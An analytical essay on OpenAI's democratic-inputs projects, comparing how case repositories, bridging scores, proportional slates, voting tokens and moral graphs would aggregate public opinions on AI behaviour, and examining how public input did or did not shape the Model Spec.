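In August 2023, 20 legal experts discussed the seed cases in six online workshops. All were lawyers from the United States or Britain, except for two American law students. For each case, they said which types of reply they would be comfortable with a member of the public receiving, and which features of the situation affected their decision. The team calls these features "key dimensions". In the game company case, they included whether the company operates in states with privacy laws, whether any users are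 minors, what kind of data it collects, how its terms of service are worded, and whether the advertisers also collect data.

GPT-4 then wrote new cases by varying one dimension at a time. The team gave it the original case, the dimension to change and the number of versions to write. These are the three versions it produced for the advertisers' data collection:

| Version | What the advertisers do | What the owner asks about |
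|---|---|---|
| Original | Not stated | Legal strategy in general |
| First variant | Collect no data | Privacy law, advertising rules and user consent |
| Second variant | Collect data but don't share it with the company | Data protection, advertising rules and user consent |
| Third variant | Collect data and share it with the company | Privacy law, advertising rules and user consent |

The middle column changes as intended, but GPT-4 also rewrote the question. The original owner doesn't seem to know which areas of law matter, while the owners in the variants name them. If people accept a general answer for the original but want a detailed one for the third variant, the reason could be the shared data or the more precise question. Comparing the variants only with one another avoids most of this problem.

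### How the public judged and rewrote cases

Members of the public had two tasks. In the first, they saw a case with five replies, one of each type, and rated each reply from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it was, how likely it was to harm them, and how likely it was to harm others who asked the same question. In the version shown at the demo day, people dragged the types of reply into categories from more to less desirable, and could put several types in the same category.

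In the second task, participants improved the cases. They could pick one of the experts' dimensions, ask the AI for a new version, and edit the text by hand. Other people then judged the new version.

Feng and colleagues describe these tasks but report no ratings, so their paper explains how to build a repository but doesn't show what the public thinks of legal advice from AI. They also hadn't decided how many judgments a case needs or how to combine them. A community could use the ratings directly or ask a representative group to deliberate until it reached a consensus. If 60% find a detailed answer appropriate and 40% find it harmful, the decision depends on which procedure the community picks. The disputes about majorities and minorities in the other projects can therefore arise within each case too.

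The team also suggested that some cases would make poor precedents, such as those on which people have no firm opinion or which lack important details. People who ask a chatbot for help usually leave out important details, as the owner of the game company did when he said nothing about children, whereas lawyers in a court establish the facts first. Excluding incomplete cases is therefore sensible in a court, but a repository without them would give a model little guidance on when to ask a follow-up question.

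### From judgments to precedents

A case becomes a precedent once it has a judgment. Feng mentioned that a developer could use the cases and ratings to fine-tune a model, or let the model look up similar cases before it replies. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares using cases with giving a model abstract principles, whose effect on a new situation is hard to predict. Cases that share certain features may help the model extend the judgments to new situations more predictably.

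*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) describes the look-up method. Software retrieves the past cases closest in meaning to the new one. A person or an LLM then marks each one as a precedent or as not applicable. The past judgments on the precedents determine the decision in the new case.

Suppose a new user runs a free puzzle game for children and shares data with advertisers. The software would probably retrieve all three variants of the mobile game case, since their wording is almost identical. The model would have to discard the first two, because only the third involves shared data. It should also detect that none of them mentions children, which might make even the third a poor guide. The second step matters most here, because cases with similar wording can differ in the one respect a lawyer would care about.

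Chen and Zhang tested the method on social media content rather than legal advice. They recruited 35 members of three Reddit communities, who decided whether to keep or remove comments, and 60 people from two demographic groups, who rated how toxic social media posts were. They compared decisions based on past cases with decisions based on written guidelines to see which came closer to each group's own judgments.

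Precedents did significantly better in four of the five groups. Accuracy rose by 16 to 23 percentage points when people used them and by 21 to 33 points when an LLM did. These results support the team's view that people often share standards they haven't managed to write down.

However, the improvement appeared only when the precedents were binding. After reviewing the past cases, participants also gave their own decisions, which could differ from the precedents, and these were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on guidelines. So the method works by holding people to what the group decided before, which helps consistency but would be a disadvantage if the group had changed its mind. OpenAI reports that many of the grant teams found public opinion changing frequently, even from day to day. Feng and colleagues planned to keep adding cases, but someone would also have to overturn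 old ones that no longer reflected the group's views.

An LLM might also copy the recorded decisions without relying much on the facts. To test this, researchers could use the design of *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), which gives a model the same past cases with every decision marked "approve", every decision marked "deny", or no decisions. If changing the decisions changes the model's answer far more than changing the facts does, the detail that experts and the public put into the cases has little effect.

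### Experts named in advance

Democratic Fine-Tuning argues that the moral graph has an advantage because nobody has to decide beforehand who the experts are. By that standard, Case Law is flawed from the start, because its team chose experts by their degrees, licences and professional practice, and these experts decided which features of a case mattered before the public had seen any cases. An attendee at the demo day raised the same concern, writing "how to choose the expert?" in the notes.

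Feng answered that professionals have a detailed understanding of the ethics of their field which LLMs lack, and that a model serving users in that field should draw on it. This is convincing for legal advice. 500 people cannot discover whether a law on children's data applies to a game by judging which story sounds wiser, and a licence is a reasonable sign that someone knows. The evidence that expertise rises to the top of the moral graph also came from a single card.

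But lawyers are not neutral about whether a chatbot should give legal advice, since they earn their living by selling it. Some of the experts in the workshops worried about AI automating skilled work. Lawyers may also overlook things that matter to people who can't afford them. Telling a tenant facing eviction to "consult a professional" is useless if the tenant has no money, and members of the public might think the tenant's lack of money matters more than the wording of the lease. They could type it into a case themselves, but it wouldn't be among the dimensions the menu offered.

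At the April 2024 talk, Teddy Lee of OpenAI suggested dividing the work between experts and the public. Mental health experts may know best how to encourage a certain outcome, but the public should help decide whether a chatbot should send a distressed user to a human or keep talking, because that is partly a question of what ought to happen. *Chain of Alignment* later divided the work in much the same way. Case Law mixes expert and public questions, because a dimension such as "involvement of minors" is both a legal fact and a judgment about who deserves protection.

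The team's next project, PolicyPad, lets experts write a policy together and test it on cases as they go. Feng said that experts in early workshops easily got lost in small wording changes, which made little use of their professional experience. Groups that rewrite texts through discussion may well have the same problem.

Cases can preserve conditions that the other formats lose. The woman in the moral graph trial approved her card "only with fellow Christians", but that condition was lost. In a case repository, she could have approved a religious reply to a Christian user and rejected the same reply to a Muslim one, and the repository would have kept both judgments. This would require a case that mentions the user's religion, so an expert would have to name religion as a dimension or a participant would have to add it by hand.

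A general principle is harder to express through cases. People who thought it wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions could give every refusal the lowest rating, and their objection would count each time. But the repository would not record the principle behind those ratings, so these people would have to win the argument again in every new case.

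## One set of opinions under different rules

The nine teams recruited different people and asked them different questions, so comparing their results can't show how much the rules mattered. The example below uses an invented population so that we can keep the opinions fixed and change only the rule. It simplifies each team's rule and isn't evidence of what the public thinks.

Suppose 100 people are deciding how an AI assistant should handle medical questions. Group A has 60 members, group B has 30 and group C has 10. Each person rates four statements from 0 to 6 by how fully the statement captures their opinion, and everyone in a group gives the same ratings.

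| Short name | Statement | A (60) | B (30) | C (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | Give detailed answers from medical research, but refuse dangerous requests | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Emergency | Tell users to call the emergency services if a life may be at risk | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Referral | Give no personal medical advice and send users to a professional | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| No refusals | Answer every question in full and never refuse | 0 | 0 | 6 |

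Detail is group A's full view, Referral is group B's, and No refusals is group C's. Everybody accepts Emergency, but it covers only a small part of what any group wants. Group C's view is roughly that of the people in Collective Dialogues who thought it wrong to restrict an assistant's answers.

### Counting the ratings

The most obvious method is to take the average, and Detail wins with (60 × 6 + 30 × 1 + 10 × 1) ÷ 100 = 4.0. Collective Dialogues instead used each statement's support in its least supportive group. If we score each statement by the lowest of its three group averages, Emergency wins with 3, because each of the others is rated 1 or 0 by at least one group.

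But Emergency wins only if the facilitators list A, B and C as the groups. If they instead list two age groups, each with 30 members of A, 15 of B and 5 of C, both groups have the same averages as the whole population. Detail then wins with 4.0, even though the opinions and the formula are unchanged.

Participants in Collective Dialogues said whether they agreed with a statement instead of rating it, so each person had to decide how much they needed to like a statement before agreeing with it. If people agree with any statement they would rate 3 or higher, Emergency has 100% support and Detail has 60%. If they agree only with statements they would rate 4 or higher, support for Emergency falls to zero and Detail wins.

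| Method | Detail | Emergency | Referral | No refusals | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.6 | Detail |
| Average with A, B and C weighted equally | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | Emergency |
| Lowest average among A, B and C | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Emergency |
| Lowest average among two mixed age groups | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.6 | Detail |
| Share who rate it 3 or higher | 60% | 100% | 30% | 10% | Emergency |
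| Share who rate it 4 or higher | 60% | 0% | 30% | 10% | Detail |
| Lowest share among A, B and C who rate it 4 or higher | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Four-way tie |

In the last row, bridging produces a tie. Polis's group-informed consensus would break it, but only through its correction for groups that have cast few votes. Detail would win with nearly twice Referral's score, simply because A is twice the size of B.

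The adjustable formula from Konya and colleagues can make either Detail or Emergency win, depending on alpha. If we divide the ratings by 6 to turn them into shares and weight each group by its size, Detail wins when alpha is zero and Emergency wins once alpha reaches about 0.97. Even 100 sets of honest ratings don't give us a reason to choose an alpha of 0.9 over 1.

### Changing the number of places

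A slate can include several statements, so it avoids some of this conflict. The number of places then matters a great deal. Under Process 1, the procedure that Fish and colleagues designed, the same ratings give these slates:

| Places | People per place | Slate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Emergency |
| 2 | 50 | Detail, Emergency |
| 5 | 20 | Detail three times, Referral, Emergency |
| 10 | 10 | Detail six times, Referral three times, No refusals |

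On the five-place slate, three copies of Detail represent all of A and one copy of Referral represents 20 members of B. The remaining ten members of B and ten of C share the last place. Emergency is their best shared option because both groups rate it 3. On the ten-place slate, ten people are enough to claim a statement, so C gets No refusals. Emergency drops out because nobody needs a compromise.

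The fairness condition behind the method is weaker than the procedure, so it would also allow a five-place slate with Detail three times and Referral twice. All 30 members of B would be matched to Referral, along with all ten members of C, who rate it 1. C's members would be badly represented, but ten people are too few for a valid complaint when a place requires 20. On average, people would even rate the statement they were matched to slightly higher, at 5.5 instead of 5.4. Process 1 avoids this slate because each round is based on the least satisfied person among those the new statement will represent, not on the group's total satisfaction.

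### Spending tokens

If everyone has one token and spends it on their favourite, Detail gets 60 votes, Referral 30 and No refusals 10. Emergency gets none, although it is the only statement that nobody rates below 3.

The "No refusals" option can win this kind of vote only if C's members have more tokens than everyone else. To beat A's 60 votes, each member of C needs more than 6 tokens in weighted voting. In quadratic voting, each needs more than 36, because 36 tokens give six votes.

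The result also depends on how people use their tokens. Suppose everyone has 47 tokens under quadratic voting and casts as many votes for each statement as the rating they gave it. A member of A would cast 6, 3 and 1 votes, using 36 + 9 + 1 = 46 tokens. The totals would be 400 for Detail, 300 for Emergency, 250 for Referral and 60 for No refusals, the same order as the average ratings. Detail still wins, but Emergency moves from last place to second.

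### What the ratings leave out of a moral graph

The ratings don't determine a moral graph, because they don't show which values people would judge wiser. Suppose an interviewer has turned the four statements into values cards, ignoring for now that a card has trouble expressing "never refuse". Each set of arrows below is compatible with the ratings:

| Arrows the voters agree on | Top card | Its PageRank score | Second card |
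|---|---|---|---|
| Detail → Emergency; Referral → Emergency | Emergency | 0.47 | Three tied at 0.18 |
| The same two, plus Emergency → No refusals | No refusals | 0.41 | Emergency, 0.34 |
| From each card to every card that more people rated higher | Detail | 0.45 | Emergency, 0.24 |

In the second row, the top card is one that 90 of the 100 people rated 0. A card with those ratings can still come first if they read a convincing story, perhaps about a patient who was harmed because an assistant withheld something.

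To find out which graph is right, a team would need to choose pairs of cards and collect votes on which card in each pair is wiser, separately for each context. Klingefjord and colleagues regard this extra information as an advantage. They suggest that knowing how people think values fit together could resolve some impasses in social choice theory, though they don't work this out in detail.

In the third row, voters call a value wiser whenever they already preferred it. Group A is a majority, so it decides every arrow that involves Detail, and the moral graph amounts to a majority vote. The method therefore depends on people being able to distinguish "wiser" from "closer to my opinion". In the trial, most participants whose value ranked lower endorsed the winner, which suggests that many people can make this distinction, at least when the two values are related.

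### Adding a fifth statement

Suppose the groups discuss the question and someone proposes "Answer in detail, say when a doctor is needed, and explain any refusal". All three groups rate it 5.

A statement that everyone finds nearly perfect wins on average rating, and it wins on lowest group average whichever groups the facilitators list. It has 100% support if only ratings of 4 or higher count as agreement, and it ties with Emergency if ratings of 3 also count. It replaces Emergency on the five-place slate. But it doesn't change the ten-place slate, and it gets no votes when each person has one token, because each group still has a favourite that it rates 6.

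Even those results can change if the discussion also changes people's minds. Suppose everyone now rates the new statement 6 and lowers their other ratings by a point, leaving any 0s unchanged. The new statement then wins every count in the first table, fills every place on both slates and receives all 100 tokens. In the moral graph, it would start at the bottom and stay there until somebody wrote a story that led to it.

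So writing a better option can matter more than choosing between rules, which is a good argument for the projects built around discussion. However, the rating of 5 was an assumption, and many disputes may have no such statement. The new wording also leaves out which requests the assistant should refuse, which is what A and C disagree about. They might stop rating it 5 once the assistant refused a question.

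### Rewards for exaggerating

So far everyone has rated the statements honestly, but when the highest average wins, B and C would do better to exaggerate. They prefer Emergency to Detail, so they could rate Emergency 6 and Detail 0. Emergency would then average 4.2 and beat Detail, which would average 3.6. If A responded by rating Emergency 0, Emergency's average would drop to 2.4 and Detail would win again.

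Bridging has the same weakness. If A's members give 0 to every statement except Detail, the lowest group average is 0 for each of the other statements but still 1 for Detail. A, the largest group, thus uses a rule that protects minorities to get its own full view adopted. If B's members also give 0 to everything except Referral, all four statements tie at 0.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a limit on rules that choose a single winner from people's rankings of the options. If such a rule can handle any combination of rankings, can pick any of at least three options and doesn't let one person dictate the result, someone will sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* adds that voters might not act on this, because they would need to know a lot about how others are voting and work out the best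 response.

Participants in the OpenAI trials were mostly strangers with little to gain from a result that wasn't binding, so exaggeration was probably rare. If a company promised to follow the results, organised groups would have much more reason to exaggerate.

### Why no rule is neutral

With only two options, there is a strong case for majority rule. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that works for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always responds to extra support, even by breaking a tie. Majority rule chooses Detail over Emergency by 60 votes to 40.

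Even then, majority rule doesn't measure how much people would gain or lose. If A's members rated Detail 4 instead of 6, Detail would still beat Emergency by 60 votes to 40. But A's members would gain only one point each from that choice, or 60 in total, while the members of B and C would lose two points each, or 80 in total.

With three or more options, majority preferences can be circular, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. For example, three equal groups might rank policies P, Q and R in different orders. The first group prefers P to Q to R, the second Q to R to P, and the third R to P to Q. Two-thirds of people then prefer P to Q, two-thirds prefer Q to R and two-thirds prefer R to P, so every policy loses to another.

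A facilitator can then choose the winner by choosing the order of the votes. If Q faces R first, Q wins and then loses to P. If P faces R first, R wins and then loses to Q. In both cases, participants vote sincerely and the majority decides each vote.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty isn't limited to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions for a procedure that turns individual rankings into a collective ranking:

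- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

With more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions, so a designer has to give up at least one or use more information than rankings contain.

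Most of the teams collected more than rankings, so Arrow's theorem doesn't apply directly to their rules. But the extra information is useful only if it means the same thing for different people. Counting agreement assumes that everyone says "agree" at the same level of support. Averaging also assumes that a one-point step is equally large for every person and at every part of the scale.

For example, the scale in the abortion trial labelled a rating of 3 "well" and a rating of 6 "exceptionally". If the researchers had given "well" 4.5 points and kept 0, 1 and 6 unchanged, Emergency would average 4.5 and beat Detail. The slates wouldn't change, because Process 1 uses only the order of the ratings. Fish and colleagues point out this advantage, although the process still depends on one person's "well" being a lower rating than another person's "exceptionally".

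People may also use the same scale differently. If A's members gave twice as many points as everyone else for the same strength of preference, a fair comparison would halve their ratings. Detail and Referral would then tie at 2.2, with Emergency just behind at 2.1. Arrow thought it was meaningless to compare strength of preference between people, but another economist, Amartya Sen, concluded from Arrow's theorem that good collective decisions need such comparisons. Averaging ratings relies on these comparisons, so a team that does it is siding with Sen, even if unintentionally.

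Choosing in stages gives a facilitator further influence. Suppose the team shortlists the two statements whose lowest group average is highest, then holds a majority vote between them. Emergency goes through with 3, and Detail and Referral tie for the other place with 1 each, so the facilitator picks one. Detail would beat Emergency by 60 to 40, but Referral would lose to it by 30 to 70. The tie-break therefore decides whether Emergency wins, even though Emergency wasn't in the tie.

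The calculations above don't support a conclusion as strong as that of the political scientist William Riker, who concluded from Arrow's theorem that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. With honest ratings and equal votes, neither Referral nor No refusals wins any count in the first table outright. The opinions narrow the choice to Detail and Emergency, and the rule determines whether the winner is what a majority fully wants or what everyone can accept. Neither answer is more neutral, because preferring one means taking a view on how much a majority may ask of a minority.

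### What the real designs let through

The real projects also differed in what people could submit and in what happened when they continued to disagree:

| Project | What people could submit | What the process favoured | What it tended to filter out | What happened to lasting disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | Answers in an interview, which became values cards | Values that voters judged wiser | Prohibitions, group interests and claims about what others must do | The graph gave no recommendation for some conflicts, and the ranking ignored arrows that formed a loop |
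| Collective Dialogues | Written answers and agree votes | Answers with support in every listed group | Answers that one listed group disliked | No direct method; facilitators chose among the drafted clauses |
| Aligned | Guidelines and ratings | Guidelines with support from both sides of the main division | Guidelines with one-sided support, or rated helpful by under 80% | Disputed guidelines stayed out of the constitution |
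| Recursive Public | Short statements and votes | Statements with at least 70% agreement | Statements that divided people | The team reported it and planned narrower rounds |
| Generative Social Choice | Long written answers and example ratings | Statements that fit a large enough share of people closely | Views held by too few people to claim a place | Opposing statements appeared side by side |
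| Inclusive.AI | Discussion, then tokens for four options | Options that attracted the most votes | Ideas missing from the ballot, and votes against an option | The losing options dropped out |
| Deliberation at Scale | Spoken views and statements in small calls | Wording that a small group accepted | Objections that nobody took up, and conditions lost in a summary | Most statements did not count as agreed |
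| Rappler | Spoken or typed views in focus groups | Ideas that an LLM found in the discussion | Views that the software misheard or the LLM missed | Contradictory ideas could stay on the list |
| Case Law | Ratings of replies, and new versions of cases | Judgments about particular situations | General principles | Each community had to choose a way to settle it |

Group C could have proposed "never refuse" in most of these projects, but it would rarely have appeared in the result. Except in Generative Social Choice and Case Law, it would have appeared only if C's members had persuaded people outside their group or got the statement onto a ballot, or if a team had reported it as a point of dispute.

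A design that preserves more disagreement is not necessarily better. The ten-place slate represents all 100 people perfectly, but it gives the assistant conflicting instructions when someone asks about a drug's side effects, which Emergency on its own does not do.

A policy that contains only Emergency is also easier to misread. It looks like a consensus on medical questions, and a developer can't tell from it whether people disagreed about everything else or never discussed it. Publishing the rejected statements, along with their support in each group, would show which. Konya and colleagues and Fish and colleagues both released data from their trials, so outsiders can check some of what their final texts leave out.

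## Decisions made outside the aggregation rule

Someone has to choose the question and the participants before any votes are counted, and decide afterwards whether to use the result. OpenAI and the grant teams shared these decisions in 2023. OpenAI made nearly all of them itself when it ran its own public-input exercise in 2025. Outsiders can recount the votes if the data is published, but the data can't include the opinions of people who weren't invited.

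### Before the count

OpenAI reported in January 2024 that people whom some teams recruited online tended to be optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to be more supportive of how AI models behave. The same pattern appeared in the Collective Dialogues medical trial. No aggregation rule corrects for this by itself, because each is applied as if the participants were the whole population.

Suppose 20% of people are rarely online and share a view of AI that nobody else holds. They would deserve one statement on a slate of five. If a team recruits participants through a website and reaches none of these people, the slate can fully meet the fairness condition without including their view. Bridging has the same problem, because a group with no members in the sample can't be the least supportive one. A team can give extra weight to an underrepresented group only if the sample includes some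 of its members.

Most teams had serious difficulty recruiting people across the digital divide, because most available platforms didn't reach them. OpenAI suggests investing in outreach and better tools. Rappler's experience shows why a team may need both. Its spoken sessions included people whose words Whisper then transcribed incorrectly.

Many teams reported that opinions changed from day to day, but OpenAI gives no figures for these changes, which makes them hard to interpret. People may have reconsidered, the participants may have been different each day, or they may not have had much of an opinion to begin with. Asking the same people the same question a week apart, with no discussion in between, would help to separate these explanations. A developer should consult people more often if they really do change their minds, but people with no settled view probably need more time to think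 before anyone counts their votes.

OpenAI concludes that a process should be thorough enough to find the values that people rarely change, and sensitive or frequent enough to detect changes in their views. Participants in Collective Dialogues seem to have wanted something similar: on average, 85% supported a clause calling for the policy to be expanded and updated regularly. But regular updates give agenda power to whoever sets the dates. If opinion swings back and forth, a company that decides when to hold the next vote can wait for a result it likes.

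The teams also chose most of what participants saw first, from example messages to whole ballots. In Collective Dialogues, people read background material before they gave their opinions, so they were probably less likely to raise risks missing from it. Giving half the participants different material would show how much it influenced them.

### What language models added and left out

Nearly every project used AI, often OpenAI's own models. Democratic Fine-Tuning, Collective Dialogues, Generative Social Choice and Case Law all relied on GPT-4 for interviewing, drafting or prediction. Even if OpenAI had no wish to influence the results, GPT-4's tendencies could have affected all four projects. For example, if GPT-4 tends to soften strong opinions, it may have done so in each project, and comparing their results would not reveal it.

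Some participants were nervous about using AI to write policy and wanted to know when and how a process used it. OpenAI reports that the public still saw Collective Dialogues, which left some steps to people, as trustworthy and legitimate. However, people can trust a process without being able to tell whether the software has lost their view.

Lequeu and colleagues tested predicted votes and found that they can badly misrepresent some groups. Summaries are harder to test because someone has to decide what a faithful summary would contain.

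*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) simplifies the problem by using questions that people can answer with "yes", "no" or "I am not sure". Its data come from a 2023 British experiment in which LLMs wrote consensus statements for groups of about five people. The study takes 301 questions, each with the written opinions of three to six participants, and expands them into 6,020 prompts to test how vulnerable and robust the models are. With so few opinions per prompt, a model that ignores one should be fairly easy to notice. But a yes-or-no format can't show when a model drops a condition such as "only with fellow Christians".

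A dataset from OpenAI shows more directly what is lost when software shortens a list of opinions. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) uses answers that about 1,000 people in 19 countries gave in the company's 2025 exercise. For each invented message to a chatbot, participants saw six criteria for a good reply and rated each from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria, which other participants didn't see.

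After removing unusable answers, the researchers had 986 messages with an average of about 15 criteria each. They released the full lists, including contradictory criteria, and a short version that usually has four criteria per message. To make the short version, language models and human reviewers rewrote every criterion as something the model should do, merged the ones that meant the same thing, and looked for the highest-rated criteria that didn't conflict.

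In one message, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The full list of criteria includes stating a clear moral objection to discriminating against women and keeping a neutral tone instead of scolding the manager. Both had positive average ratings, but the short version omits them. Its four criteria are to warn about the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, point out the business advantages of having women in leadership, and not encourage men-only job advertisements. A model following these criteria would tell the manager that discrimination is risky and bad for business, but it would have no instruction to say that it is wrong. The values card that replaced "Don't do it" had lost a moral conclusion in much the same way.

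Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants. They tested both versions in a follow-up with 982 people, 297 of whom were new. These people ranked three replies to each of 140 of the messages. The short version ordered pairs of replies the same way as the crowd 76% of the time, and the full version 75% of the time.

The crowd's ranking is an average, so the shorter list may serve some people worse even though it appears to match that ranking as well as the full list does. If 14 of 17 people prefer reply A and three prefer reply B, a list that ignores the three still gets a perfect score. Scores from both versions matched individual people's choices only a little over 60% of the time. Reporting that figure separately for people whose criteria were dropped would show whether the shorter list served them worse.

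The full version combines opinions by multiplying a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average gets 5 × 2 = 10 points, the same as one that a single participant writes and rates 10 (10 × 1 = 10). This gives unusual views a lot of weight, perhaps too much, because nobody else had a chance to object to that participant's criterion.

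### From the grants to the Collective Alignment team

In January 2024 OpenAI announced that it was forming a "Collective Alignment" team of researchers and engineers to build a system for collecting public input on model behaviour and encoding it into OpenAI's systems. The team would also keep working with the grant teams, including on pilots that used their prototypes to help steer models. Tyna Eloundou and Teddy Lee wrote the plan.

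The first reported effect on the Model Spec came a year later. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which accompanied the February 2025 version, OpenAI said it wanted to consider much broader public input in future. To prepare, it had been running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI wrote that these studies had "directly informed some modifications", but outsiders can't check this claim without knowing which modifications it meant.

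OpenAI gave much more detail about its August 2025 exercise. Eloundou was a core contributor, which provided some continuity with the 2024 plan, but the method OpenAI described did not use a moral graph, a bridging score, a proportional slate or voting tokens. The grant programme may have influenced the exercise indirectly, for instance by showing how much depends on recruitment. But OpenAI's account doesn't mention any of the grant prototypes, so using them to steer models is best treated as something the company said it intended to do.

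### Comparing the public with the Model Spec

According to OpenAI, participants in the 2025 exercise reviewed between 5 and 20 invented messages, ranked four possible replies to each and explained their choices. They did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI instead gave it to a reasoning model, called the Model Spec Ranker, which ranked the same replies by what the document implied. Where the model's rankings differed from the participants', the Model Spec might need to change.

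| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| Which principles to ask about | OpenAI |
| Which user messages to show | OpenAI, from synthetic messages |
| What the possible replies said | Language models, mostly imitating different points of view |
| Which reply was better | Participants |
| What the Model Spec implied about the replies | The Model Spec Ranker |
| Which changes to propose | A reasoning model in one version of the process, a researcher in the other |
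| Which changes to adopt | OpenAI's internal review |

On average, participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time when it ran on GPT-5 Thinking. Agreement was particularly high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed with it mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

An average of 80% could mean that everyone agreed with the ranker on four comparisons out of five, or that four-fifths of people always agreed with it and the rest never did. In the second case, the document would be failing a large minority completely. OpenAI says it concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements to future research.

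The ranker may also have inflated the agreement figure. OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training used human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec. If that training led it to favour replies that people like, its rankings would match participants' fairly often whatever the Model Spec contained. One could test this by giving the ranker a deliberately altered Model Spec, or none at all, and measuring how far agreement fell.

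OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording and kept the wording that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other version, a researcher read the answers and suggested changes, and a reasoning model judged whether participants' written explanations supported them. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, and the automated version missed this. But a researcher can't read every answer if there are many more participants.

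OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated its guidelines for generating political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) covers two areas in which OpenAI did not adopt proposals, tailored political content and erotica.

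OpenAI had sensible reasons for caution in both cases. Someone who ranks four replies to one message sees how each would serve that user, but not what would happen if a model wrote persuasive political messages for millions of people. OpenAI also points out that participants judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on the model. It could have put these concerns to the participants and asked them to rank the replies again, which would have shown whether they still wanted the change.

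Both proposals would have loosened restrictions. In 2023, some people in Collective Dialogues thought it wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, but they were too few to prevail. A much milder version of their position had enough support to become a proposal in 2025, but it failed in a review where participants had no vote.

OpenAI also said that it would be less likely to adopt changes to instructions higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy. The top level contains hard rules that users and developers can't override, and lower levels contain defaults that they can. The public therefore had most influence over behaviour that individual users could often change for themselves. Limiting public influence is reasonable for a rule against helping someone make a bomb, which a survey of 1,000 people shouldn't be able to remove. But people who dislike a hard rule have no other way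 round it, so they lose the most from this limit.

### The 2026 revision

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes how the company writes the Spec. Anyone at OpenAI can comment or propose a change, and a broad set of people from different departments approves the final version. Dozens of employees have contributed text. The post also attributes many changes since 2024 to public feedback, including "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs", but doesn't connect particular changes to particular efforts.

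On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI says that these principles were already in the document and that the new structure is meant to explain why the model behaves as it does.

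Neither Infobae's report nor Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions a survey, a vote or a grant project as a source of the five values. Both report that OpenAI will improve the Model Spec using research, real-world use and feedback, and Infobae adds that the company invited comments on the values and the trade-offs between them. In both accounts, public input begins after the revision is published.

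The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, writes that few people would disagree with the five values, but that they often conflict. A public vote on them would have the same weakness as the vote on "cultural sensitivity" in the Recursive Public. OpenAI would learn much more by asking people about the trade-offs, such as whether an assistant should comply when someone who told it not to let them order sweets later asks for a lava cake. Mowshowitz reports that, under the updated spec, the assistant should check first and comply only if the user explicitly overrides the earlier instruction. He would let people bind themselves more firmly. Participants could usefully debate this without any technical knowledge.

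The revision also dropped most of the detailed guidance on style and left the model to adapt to each user, so some questions no longer need a collective decision. That seems right for tone and length, since one person's preference for short answers doesn't harm anyone else. Adapting to each user wouldn't settle a dispute about political persuasion or dangerous information, where other people bear some of the consequences.

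### Participation without power

*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) examines earlier projects that collected preferences for training models, including a dataset from 1,500 English speakers. It argues that participants in such projects provide input but have no power over the final configuration of the models, even when a project gives them room for debate.

Marci Harris's description of the 2023 grants as "market research" fits the 2025 exercise fairly well. OpenAI asked a sample of people which behaviour they preferred, then decided what to do about it. A company that can choose among the results will find it easiest to adopt the ones it already agrees with. Some of the 2025 proposals only clarified confusing wording, because what participants wanted already fitted the existing principles. Adopting those proposals improves the document but doesn't show that the public can change the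 company's mind. Even if everyone involved is sincere, the company can adopt mostly what it already agreed with and still cite the consultation as a reason to trust its decisions.

OpenAI replies that these were non-binding experiments with process. It offered the 2023 grants to fund "experiments in setting up a democratic process". It called the 2025 exercise an early-stage experiment and listed its faults at length, including that it never showed participants the final proposals.

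The reply is convincing for 2023, when nobody knew whether the methods worked, and partly convincing for 2025. The 2025 participants had to read English, about a third of them lived in the United States, and they judged model responses without weighing one principle against another. Binding OpenAI to their rankings would have given about 1,000 people power over everyone else who uses its models, without giving people with poor access to digital technology any more say.

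A non-binding experiment can't test how well a process works when people have a reason to manipulate it. To test that, OpenAI would have to give up some control over a real decision. It could start with a single default setting, which users could override if the public chose badly, and promise in advance to adopt any wording that meets the thresholds for overall and group support from *Chain of Alignment*.
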